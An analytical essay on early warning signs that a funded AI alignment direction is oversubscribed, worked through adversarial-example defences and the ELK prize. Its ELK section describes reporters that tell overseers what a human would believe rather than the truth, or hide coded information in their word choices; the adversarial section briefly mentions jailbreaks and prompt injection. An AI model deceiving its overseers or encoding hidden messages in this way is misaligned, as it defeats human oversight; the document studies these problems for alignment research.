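# Early signs that a funded AI alignment direction has become oversubscribed

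## What an oversubscribed direction is and how to test a warning sign

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when those systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Foundations and government institutes fund some of this research, often through calls for proposals, in which the funder names a problem, sets aside money and invites researchers to apply. In 2025, for instance, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a $40 million call for technical AI safety research. A *direction* is a research problem or method that a funder can name in such a call.

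A research direction is oversubscribed when a funding call, or fashion, draws in more people than the direction can use. Late arrivals then repeat earlier work or take on minor remaining problems, while neighbouring problems have too few researchers. Five measurable signals might help a funder notice this before the next round of grants, and six past or present surges in research offer a way to test them. Four are in or near alignment: adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), eliciting latent knowledge or ELK (getting a model to report what it knows), sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a neural network's internal activity into readable parts) and safety evaluations of AI systems. The other two are nanotechnology after 2000 and research on COVID-19.

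### Two meanings of "oversubscribed"

In grant-making, a call is usually said to be oversubscribed when more people apply than the funder can pay. The foundation behind NeurIPS, one of the three large machine-learning conferences, chose six recipients from 134 applications for its 2026 education and outreach grants, as NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter. For its workshops, NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102. Acceptance rates ranged from 21.5% in Sydney to 25.4% in Paris, which the organisers attributed to the number of proposals and rooms at each site. They evidently thought more of the workshops were worth holding, since they wrote that "we wish we could have accepted many more workshops". A rejection rate of this kind shows how demand compares with the money or rooms available, but it doesn't show whether the next proposal in line was worth accepting.

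A funder choosing between directions needs a different meaning. From here on, "oversubscribed" means that a direction is so crowded that the next project there would add less, in expectation, than the same money would add elsewhere. The invented returns below show how much the two meanings can differ. Every project costs the same, and the values are in arbitrary units.

| Project | Value it adds in direction A | Value it adds in direction B |
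|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 10 |
| 2nd | 18 | 9 |
| 3rd | 16 | 8 |
| 4th | 14 | 7 |
| 5th | 12 | 6 |
| 6th | 8 | 5 |
| 7th | 5 | 4 |

Suppose 60 teams apply to work on direction A and five on direction B, and the funder pays for four projects in each. It turns away 56 teams in A and one in B, so A is badly oversubscribed in the everyday sense. But a fifth project would add 12 units of value in A and 6 in B, so the right response is to move money into A.

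If the funder keeps adding projects in A while B stays at four, the sixth project in A adds 8, which is still more than the 6 that a fifth project in B would add. The seventh project in A would add only 5. A is therefore oversubscribed in the second sense once it has six projects, even if only one applicant is left in the queue.

v_A(n) is the value of the nth project in A, and v_B(m) is the value of the mth project in B. With n projects in A and m in B, A is oversubscribed when v_A(n + 1) < v_B(m + 1) because v_A fell as n grew. The requirement that v_A fell distinguishes a crowded direction from a weak one. After four projects in each, B's next project adds less than A's, but B is not crowded, because even its first project, at 10, adds less than A's fifth.

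Past averages are a poor guide here. The first six projects in A add 14.7 each on average, and the first four in B add 8.5, so a funder who judged by track record would fund the seventh project in A and lose a unit of value. Real returns are also less regular than those in the table and may rise before they fall, for example when an early project builds a tool that makes the next three cheaper. Nobody observes v directly, and the value of research emerges years later, if at all, so a funder has to rely on signals.

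### The five signals

- Topic share is the direction's papers or applications divided by all those in a stated pool. A rising share means that the direction is growing faster than its neighbours, perhaps at their expense.
- The near-duplicate rate is the fraction of projects that closely match at least one other project in the same pool, typically on a comparison of their texts. As it climbs, a further grant is more likely to buy something the funder already has, though some repetition is deliberate replication.
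- Novelty per paper is how far a paper's content lies from the most similar earlier papers. A fall suggests that authors are filling ever smaller gaps, but a field that is maturing normally can produce the same fall.
- Citation concentration is the share of a direction's citations that goes to its few most-cited papers. If nearly all citations go to a handful of founding papers, later researchers are probably building little on one another's work.
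- Relabelling means describing work in a programme's vocabulary without changing what the work does. Where it is common, the direction has grown more on paper than in the laboratory, and new money may be paying for old plans.

None of these measures v. Each is a symptom that crowding could produce and that something else could produce too.

### Topic share, worked through

Topic share is the easiest of the five to compute. For round t it is

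s_t = n_t / N_t

where n_t is the number of applications in the direction and N_t the number in the whole pool. Suppose a funder receives 300 applications in each of two rounds, 30 of them on one direction in round one and 75 in round two. The share goes from 10% to 25%, a rise of 15 percentage points.

Could chance account for it? The standard check pools the two rounds to get a common share, p = 105/600 = 0.175, and computes the standard error of the difference:

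SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/300 + 1/300)] = √[0.175 × 0.825 × 0.00667] ≈ 0.031

The standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points. Dividing the 15-point rise by it gives z ≈ 4.8. If the underlying share had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one in a million pairs of rounds. This calculation treats applications as independent, so it is less reliable if one laboratory submits five related proposals. With 20 applications a round instead of 300, the same rise from 10% to 25% would be a move from two applications to five, and z would be only about 1.2.

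So the growth is real, but it doesn't show that the direction is crowded, because the formula doesn't include the value of the next project. The 75 applicants might be competing for the seventh slot in direction A or the second. A funder who had just published a call for proposals on a neglected problem would hope to see this jump.

When measuring a direction's share of research, the choice of which papers to count matters as much as the arithmetic. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found largely by searching for work on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which many alignment funders would not count as their topic. With a narrower definition of safety, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) is the largest topic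 at the main machine-learning conferences. A direction could make up a tenth of the first pool of papers and a negligible part of the second.

### Alarm date, acknowledgement date and lead time

A signal is useful as a warning only if it comes before the problem is widely known. We can test this by comparing two dates. The *alarm date* is the first date on which the signal, computed only from data available at that time, crosses a threshold set in advance. The *acknowledgement date* is the date of the first prominent public statement by people in the field that the direction is crowded or yields too little. *Lead time* is the acknowledgement date minus the alarm date.

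Suppose the number of papers on a method crosses the threshold in 2021. The 2021 count is not complete until January 2022, so the alarm date is January 2022. If a well-known researcher publishes an essay in October 2022 saying the method has disappointed, the lead time is nine months. If the essay had come out in October 2021, the lead time would be minus three months, and the alarm would have been useless. Dating the alarm to the middle of 2021, when the papers were appearing, would add about half a year of warning that no funder could have had.

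The acknowledgement date only roughly marks when a direction became oversubscribed. Researchers may keep quiet about crowding for years because their grants depend on the direction, or they may write a direction off too soon. If nobody has called a direction crowded, lead time can't be measured, and a warning sign could be either false or early.

The same rules apply to all six surges:

- The count alarm fires when the number of papers per year grows at least 2.5-fold over the year before.
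- The share alarm fires when topic share at least doubles in a year.
- For near-duplicates, novelty, citation concentration and relabelling, the alarm fires when the direction's value lies outside the range found in comparison directions of similar size.

These thresholds are illustrative, since no theory of research returns implies 2.5 rather than 2 or 3. The count and share rules also overlap, depending on how fast the pool grows. If the pool stays level, a direction needs twice as many papers to double its share. If the pool grows by a quarter, it needs 2.5 times as many, so the two rules have the same threshold. If the pool grows faster than that, the count rule is easier to meet.

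The range rule produces many false alarms when there are few comparison directions, and a funder can usually find only a few. If an ordinary direction is compared with five others, it has a two in six chance of having the highest or lowest value, so the rule would flag a third of ordinary directions. If only the side that suggests crowding counts, it would flag one in six. With k comparison directions, the false alarm rate is 2/(k + 1), or 1/(k + 1) for one side, so getting the one-sided rate down to 5% takes 19 comparison directions.

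Both the cases and the rules were chosen with hindsight. The six surges were included because they were already known to be surges, and the thresholds are round numbers picked with a fair idea of how the paper counts had moved. The rules will therefore look better on these cases than on the next one. The list also leaves out the many directions that grew quickly and stayed productive, which a funder would need to know how often an alarm is false.

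### What a funder can see, and when

Applications provide the earliest evidence, because a funder has them on the day the call closes, before anyone has done the work, and can immediately measure topic share and find near-duplicates. But outsiders rarely see them, and the wording of the call shapes what people send. Submission counts have also become easier to inflate. NeurIPS ran Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track. It flagged every window of text in 273 of them (28.2%), which suggests substantial use of AI throughout, but not that a model wrote every word. If grant applications are changing in the same way, a rise in their number may not reflect more researchers, and similar wording may not reflect similar projects.

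Preprints, which researchers post publicly without waiting for peer review, come next. Most in this field go to the repository arXiv. A funder can follow them almost as they appear through *The Guardrail*, a free website that collects new safety papers from arXiv every day and processes them with a language model. Counting papers by machine is easier than judging them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to score papers for novelty, but advises readers not to rely much on the scores.

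Conference decisions come months later than preprints, but they give the funder a pool of papers that reviewers have filtered. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September, twenty weeks later, as the date for notifying authors. Counting by calendar year can make preprints the slower measure, because a full year of them is complete only on 31 December, three months after the NeurIPS decisions. A funder who wants the speed of preprints has to count them over a rolling twelve months.

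Citations come last, because someone first has to read the paper, do new work and publish it. Studies of the peer-reviewed literature add a further delay. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023 and counted citations in January 2024, but their review appeared in 2025.

### Two public datasets on alignment

Two datasets from 2026 let anyone without access to applications try out the count and share rules. In one, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML conferences from 2019 on. The model sorted the papers into four classes, including AI safety, and sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. The two right-hand columns below divide each year's figure by the previous year's.

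| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth in count | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.9× | 2.1× |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 1.2× | 0.9× |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 2.0× | 1.5× |
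| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.3× | 1.4× |

Safety as a whole is too broad to be a direction, but it makes a decent trial run for the two alarms. Both go off in 2020 and again in 2024. The 2020 alarm rests on 17 extra papers, and a field with 26 papers in a year is too small to call crowded. The 2024 alarm reflects a real surge in safety papers, which would distort the reading of any single direction within safety. A direction that held steady at a tenth of safety papers would still have set off the share alarm when measured against machine learning as a whole, because it would have gone from 0.15% to 0.42% of all accepted papers between 2023 and 2024.

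The last row, for 2026, covers only ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS has also made its 2026 decisions, and MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, lists 94 main-track papers of its own. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. Those accepted papers equal about 43% of the dataset's total for that year. Without them, and assuming the safety share was about the same at all three conferences, ICLR and ICML together had about 420 safety papers in 2025. Growth at these two conferences, to 999 safety papers in 2026, is therefore closer to 2.4-fold, just under the count threshold, than to 1.3-fold. A funder who read the row as a full year would see a slowdown that may not exist.

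The design has other limits. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, and there is no clear line between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness or factual accuracy. The data leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, and much alignment research appears only there. Over the eight years, there were 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm). For a topic that small, one or two extra papers can double the yearly count. Sparse autoencoders have no subdomain of their own.

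The makers also searched the papers' full texts for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and found one in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. That count is a lower bound, and they estimate that it misses about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the funded safety community, so a funder who sees a direction grow should not assume that its own funding call was the cause.

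The second dataset counts arXiv preprints by keyword for 23 directions from 2015 to mid-2026. It is closer to what a funder needs because it tracks directions by name, and each count comes with a link that repeats the search. Its compiler also ran one combined search for safety papers that counts each paper once. That total rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. The 2024 rise was 2.46-fold, just below the count threshold, while the rise in conference papers that year was well above it.

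Keyword counts depend heavily on the keywords. The compiler first searched for "interpretability" on its own, which brought in many general machine learning papers, and removing that term cut the count severalfold. The cleaned series grew 2.56-fold, from 257 papers in 2024 to 657 in 2025. That was enough to raise an alarm, but 15 fewer papers in 2025 would not have raised one. Research directions also get their names late, and the names change. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, barely appears in the counts before 2024, although researchers were working on it a decade earlier.

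A funder also can't safely get topic shares by dividing one of these series by another. The searches overlap, and some are subsets of others, so adding the direction counts would count some papers more than once. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Dividing the 2025 count by the combined safety total would give the method 47% of the field. But the method was by then a standard step in building commercial language models, and many of those papers are probably ordinary engineering that the safety search was not designed to catch.

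## Adversarial examples: a surge visible in the paper count

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model get it wrong, usually a photograph with changes too small for a person to see. For an image classifier f and an image x of class y, x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ stays within a fixed limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces the discovery to 2013 and notes that models are often highly confident in their wrong answers. Safety funders cared because a model with high average accuracy can still fail on an input designed to defeat it. Open Philanthropy paid the computing costs of one small project because it expected the work to "accelerate progress in adversarial, worst-case robustness".

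A defence is a method meant to keep the classifier correct for every change to the input within the limit. Showing that a defence works is hard, because a researcher who finds no harmful change may have searched badly.

### A running total and the date of the alarm

Security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of adversarial example papers on arXiv. He put the total at more than 1,000 in a reading guide last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018). Akhtar and colleagues report over 3,000 papers between their earlier survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018, and August 2021. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. Waseda had found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

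| Period | Papers added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2019 | more than 1,000 | – |
| November 2019 to August 2021 | about 2,000 | about 1,200 |
| August 2021 to September 2025 | about 10,700 | about 2,600 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 | about 2,900 |

The two middle rows are rough because "more than 1,000" and "over 3,000" are both minimums, and the second leaves out papers from before 2018. The last row depends on a classifier that the Waseda group trained on Carlini's list to recognise similar papers by their wording. In tests it gave a listed paper a higher score than an unlisted one 99.8% of the time, but its count could still include many unrelated papers because papers on this subject are rare. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched 612,495 arXiv papers and found just over 10,000 that might be related, or about one in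 60. If a classifier found all of those and wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the rest, nearly a quarter of the papers it accepted would not belong.

The count alarm, which is triggered by a 2.5-fold rise in a single year, probably did not first go off after 2019. The number of papers a year took more than five years to rise from about 1,200 to about 2,900, a total increase of only 2.4-fold.

An alarm before then is close to certain. Let a be the number of papers in 2014, the first full year after the discovery. If the yearly count had always grown less than 2.5-fold, the total for 2014 to 2019 would have been below

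a(1 + 2.5 + 2.5² + 2.5³ + 2.5⁴ + 2.5⁵) ≈ 162a

If the field produced six or fewer papers in 2014, the limit is at most 973. Carlini's list had already passed 1,000 in November 2019, so in that case the field's count met the rule at least once by the end of 2019, and the alarm date is January 2020 at the latest.

A rise from six papers to 15 in 2015 would set off the alarm much earlier, but 15 papers are too few to suggest oversubscription. A sensible funder would add a minimum size, say 100 papers a year. If the count started at six and grew at a constant rate to a total of just over 1,000 by the end of 2019, the yearly figures from 2014 to 2019 would be roughly 6, 15, 38, 96, 242 and 610. The first year above the minimum would be 2018, which puts the alarm in January 2019. If the true total was nearer 1,500, the same calculation gives 126 papers in 2017 and an alarm in January 2018. Both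 dates are estimates that assume smooth growth, and real counts fluctuate.

### The same failure, two years apart

Researchers directly tested whether the defences worked, which the paper count can't show. In 2018 Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner re-tested the defences from that year's ICLR conference. Carlini (2020) recalled in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the vast majority did nothing to improve robustness. These defences had made harmful changes harder for the standard tests to find, but no rarer. Carlini, Rando and colleagues credit the study with breaking eight defences. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) mentions that the study won the best paper award at the ICML conference, so people in the field could hardly have missed it.

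Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they chose from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Carlini had expected to find that defences had undeniably improved. He did see better habits. In all but three of the papers, the researchers had seriously tried to break their own defence, which was rare before. But the defences failed in much the same way as the earlier ones. He was most troubled that the researchers knew about this flaw and had argued at length that their own work didn't have it.

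The thirteen defences were not a random sample of published defences, so the result may not generalise. If they had been, thirteen failures out of thirteen would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of all published defences were broken (0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.79). Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that looked interesting and covered a range of strategies, which could have favoured either stronger defences or ones that experienced testers suspected they could break. All thirteen had passed peer review at a leading conference, though, so they were presumably not the worst work available.

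Repeated failures of the same kind are stronger evidence of overcrowding than a high paper count, because a young and productive direction also attracts many papers. In a productive direction, researchers should learn from each published failure, so that later failures are at least new. If the same mistake recurs after an award-winning paper has described it, the researchers who need that knowledge aren't getting it, and another paper of the same type will probably add little.

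Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a direction is oversubscribed. If 90% of oversubscribed directions and 60% of healthy ones have a surge in papers, seeing a surge raises the funder's estimate only from 20% to 27%. If 50% of oversubscribed directions and 5% of healthy ones repeat a known failure, seeing a repeated failure raises the estimate from 20% to 71%.

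Anyone can count papers, but four specialists needed two months to re-test thirteen defences. Re-testing also works only where results can be checked decisively, which is possible for defences against adversarial examples but not for much alignment research.

### Reviewers as the scarce resource

Carlini gives three causes for the run of broken defences. Evaluating a defence well is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than computer security. There are too few qualified reviewers. And authors have little reason to try hard to break their own defence, since success would leave them with a negative result they couldn't publish.

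The shortage of reviewers gets worse as more people join the field, whereas difficulty and poor incentives would cause trouble in a field of any size. Carlini estimates that 50 to 100 defences were submitted to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. With so many, he argues, at least a few flawed defences are likely to be accepted because none of their reviewers could spot the flaw.

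The number of defence papers that no expert reviews can grow much faster than the number submitted. Suppose each paper gets three reviewers, and the experts on defences can write 120 reviews between them. With 50 papers, the experts write 80% of the 150 reviews. If the organisers assign reviewers at random, the chance that a paper gets no expert is about 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the expected number of papers without one is 0.4. With 100 papers, the experts write only 40% of the reviews. The chance rises to about 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the expected number rises to about 22. Organisers who assign experts deliberately could still give every paper at least one, but most papers would then have two reviewers who can't judge the evaluation.

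A funder can calculate a similar ratio for its own calls on the day they close by dividing the number of expert reviews it can obtain by the number of applications. This ratio is a better measure of crowding than topic share because it compares the size of the direction with something the direction needs. But it can mislead when a direction has few qualified reviewers only because it is new. In that case, the funder should probably train more people rather than turn them away.

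Carlini also thought reviewers were rewarding the wrong papers. To get a defence accepted, authors had to claim that it worked under all conditions, preferably with very high accuracy, and such claims were nearly always false. Good papers with narrower claims were rejected. He would have preferred people to "do something incremental, well". So a direction can be crowded with ambitious proposals and still lack support for modest ones.

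He wrote, "I believe in this research direction", and left the question in his title open. His belief is compatible with oversubscription, because a better way of evaluating defences could add a great deal even though another defence with a weak evaluation might add almost nothing.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of the research literature by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led to the relative neglect of related robustness problems. The evidence is thin, partly because of how CSET searched. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* included adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration among its keywords for robustness, but not distributional shift, which occurs when a model is given data unlike its training data. Such a search would make adversarial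 examples look dominant even if work on distributional shift were plentiful.

### Whether the alarm came before the money

The acknowledgement can be dated to February 2019, when *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and eight co-authors, appeared. The paper called progress on defences "comparatively slow" and reported that most proposed defences were quickly shown to have incorrect or incomplete evaluations. This fits the definition of a prominent statement that a direction yields too little, whereas the 2018 re-test showed only that particular defences failed. The paper appeared a year before Carlini wrote about the shortage of reviewers.

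With a minimum size of 100 papers a year, the estimated lead time is one month if the alarm went off in January 2019, or 13 months if it went off in January 2018. If it went off in January 2020, the latest possible date, the lead time would be minus 11 months.

The largest datable programme began in the same month as the acknowledgement. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, invited prospective applicants to a meeting on 6 February about Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. Awards followed about a year later. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced on 9 April 2020 that they would lead one team (SiliconANGLE, *Intel and Georgia Tech join DARPA program to thwart attacks*, 2020). Intel described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. A University of Maryland project received $3.1 million (UMIACS, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers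 to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*).

Both estimated alarm dates fall before DARPA's meeting, and even the latest possible date falls three months before the Intel announcement, so the alarm probably came before the money. But DARPA would have learned nothing new from it, because the agency had already noticed the surge and treated it as a reason to invest. Its own summary of the programme, DARPA's *GARD*, describes "a rapidly proliferating field of research".

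DARPA's choice of what to fund matters more than its timing. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, sought theoretical foundations, principled algorithms and evaluation frameworks. By December 2021, DARPA (2021) described a testbed for assessing defences as one of the programme's core objectives. Shared tests address the difficulty of evaluation that Carlini had complained about, so part of the money went to something the crowded field lacked.

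Open Philanthropy's robustness grants raise the same question on a smaller scale. The table lists eleven, some published by Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advises. The last column shows which recipients worked on the 2018 or 2020 re-test or the 2019 guidance about evaluating defences.

| Recipient | Researcher | Grant | Source | Part in re-tests or 2019 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
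| MIT | Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy | 2019 guidance, 2020 re-test |
| University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy | – |
| University of Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Good Ventures | 2019 guidance, 2020 re-test |
| University of Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy | – |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy | 2019 guidance |
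| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy | 2018 re-test |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Good Ventures | – |
| University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki | – |
| University of Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy | – |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Good Ventures | – |
| UC Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy | – |

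Together the grants total about $5.3 million. The grant to Jia dates from August 2021, according to the page *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* on Longterm Wiki, a third-party database. That is 30 months after the acknowledgement date and at least 19 months after the alarm. The grants to Brendel, Tsipras, Xie and Schmidt were also three-year awards for early-career research, so they may belong to the same round.

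About half of the $5.3 million went to four people who had worked on the re-tests or the 2019 guidance. Others on the list, including Bethge and Hein, had exposed weak defences in separate papers. A funder that took the alarm as a reason to stop would have refused Jia's grant, and perhaps the grants to those four as well. It's far from clear that this would have been right, because if the field lacked careful evaluation, funding researchers who had already done it could have been worth more than funding a typical newcomer. The grant descriptions mention only research on robustness, so they don't show how much of the money paid for evaluation.

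### The papers kept coming

Researchers stayed in the field after the warnings of 2019 and 2020. The average number of papers per year more than doubled after August 2021, and the Waseda group's classifier identified 226 papers from August 2026 alone.

The direction's share of safety research is harder to follow. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic in the conference dataset from 2020 to 2022, and that interpretability passed it in 2023. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a different classification and finds nearly the reverse. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while a combined group of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The two papers' groups are not the same, and *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years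 with fewer than 50 papers. Still, a funder watching topic share would have seen robustness decline in one dataset and a group that includes it become the majority in the other.

The conference dataset also seems to miss most of the surge. If each of the three conferences received 50 to 100 defences a year and accepted 20% to 30% of them, together they published about 30 to 90. The dataset has only 26 safety papers of any kind for 2020, so its classifier must have placed many defences outside AI safety. A funder who relied on the dataset would have thought the topic was small, although Carlini's list showed that it was very large.

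Which part of the direction was crowded also matters. Akhtar and colleagues found over 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading conferences in three years. About 74% of those at machine learning conferences dealt with defence, compared with 40% at computer vision conferences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reports that, among papers cited in surveys of AI security, attacks have outnumbered defences since about 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. Surveys cite work that others found useful, so defences may be common at conferences but scarce in surveys because few of them lasted. Citation lag makes the surveys a poor guide to the years after 2022.

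The re-tests led to guidelines that, according to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), greatly reduced the number of low-quality defences that gain attention. That could be true even if researchers wrote just as many. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, using a filter that deliberately let in some false matches. The defences included dozens of variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. The differences between these variants don't matter when testing robustness, so an attack that broke one would very likely break the others.

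Carlini and colleagues count over thirty defences that a published re-test found ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652 papers. The rest include sound defences, false matches and an unknown number that nobody has tried to break. Researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so they tend to publish only when they can break eight or ten at once and draw a general lesson. Researchers who publish weak defences therefore face little risk of being caught, and the incentive problem that Carlini described in 2020 affects the people who check the work as well as those who produce it.

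Many researchers have moved on to language models. The Waseda group's entries for August 2026 include work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads), alongside work on altered images. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, argue that these newer problems are in a worse state than the original, simpler problem of small changes to an image, which remains largely unsolved after a decade. They warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

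An attack on an image classifier clearly succeeds if the change to the image stays within a set limit and the classifier gets the class wrong. With language models, researchers have to decide what counts as a harmful answer, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. The search for weaknesses is also harder to automate, and people still find worse failures than programs do, so passing an automated test is only weak evidence that a defence works. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but these judges make mistakes and may be open to attack themselves. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

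Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own argument: the new problems may look harder because researchers have moved from toy exercises to real security, several imperfect safeguards together may reduce failures enough in practice, and newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that ordinary failures may be getting rarer, but say that worst-case security has barely improved and that weak evaluations make any improvement hard to judge.

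Rando and colleagues blame the difficulty of the problem rather than crowding, and a problem that was always this hard would not count as oversubscribed. For image defences, the shortage of expert reviewers is the best evidence that the volume of work itself did harm. For language models, Rando and colleagues recommend work on narrow, formally defined problems where progress is measurable. A funder could support that work without deciding whether the wider direction is too crowded or simply too hard.

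## The ELK prize and later grant rounds: near-duplicate proposals

The re-tests of adversarial defences showed that researchers had repeated one another's mistakes, but only after the work was published. Contest entries and grant applications can reveal repetition before the work starts. One of the fullest public accounts of this repetition in alignment comes from a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran in January and February 2022.

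### The problem and the prize

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal of ELK as getting models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they know the answer. In the standard example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, learns to predict what the camera will show next. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they believe they know the answer.

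Two different reporters can do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* turns the information in the predictor into a plain answer. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right. If a thief takes the diamond and shows the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Training may well produce the human simulator if it is simpler and faster to compute, and the organisers asked entrants to assume that it was.

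Entrants had to propose a training method that would still produce the direct translator. A counterexample was a possible situation in which the proposed method would produce a dishonest reporter. A proposal that survived every counterexample published so far won at least $5,000. The organisers offered $50,000 for a strategy they had not considered that was either promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

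The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people by 14 January. The final total was 197. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for $274,000 in all, so nobody won the $50,000 prize. In an earlier contest, the *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, entries fell over four rounds, from 40 to 37, 12 and 10.

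### Two groups of proposals and what broke them

The organisers sorted the proposals by strategy and answered each group with a counterexample that applied to all or most of it.

Some entrants wanted to reward the reporter for varied answers. Suppose two situations produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both because it relies on the footage, whereas the direct translator gives different answers. Training that favours reporters whose answers are hard to predict should therefore favour the direct translator.

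The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It picks a possible world that fits the footage and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary but don't show whether the diamond is there. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, this reporter is simpler too, so training could still produce it. The counterexample was already on the published list, and the best proposals in the group received only honourable mentions.

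A larger group of proposals was meant to reward answers that were useful as well as varied. In the most common version, a third model guesses the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter is rewarded when the guess is good. Random answers would probably no longer be rewarded, at least if the third model had limited computing power. But the reporter could encode information for the third model in its choice of words. It might use "the diamond is there" for one state and "yes, it's still there" for another, and both sentences could be false. Proposals that this trick defeated also got honourable mentions.

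Better proposals removed the reporter's freedom in wording its answers, for example by allowing only a few possible answers, and checked that the answers were consistent with one another. The organisers then found a harder counterexample. Footage of a vault leaves many facts open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter can choose its answers about them freely without contradicting itself and use those choices as a code. Banning irrelevant questions doesn't help enough, because when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether anyone has tampered. Because this counterexample needed a substantial new assumption about the world, proposals that withstood the earlier counterexamples won prizes.

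Other entrants in the same group had the third model predict future footage or defend the sensors against tampering. These designs have the same difficulty as the first one, though someone skimming the abstracts might not have noticed the similarity.

### How much the proposals overlapped

The results post names the winners under six strategies.

| Strategy | Winning proposals named |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another model | 16 |
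| Penalise dependence on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters for ever stronger predictors | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 |
| Require the reporter's answers to change smoothly | 1 |
| Use the reporter to make and test changes to the predictor | 1 |

The named winners account for 29 of the 32 prizes, counting joint work once. Of those 29 proposals, 27 shared a strategy with at least one other, a near-duplicate rate of 93%.

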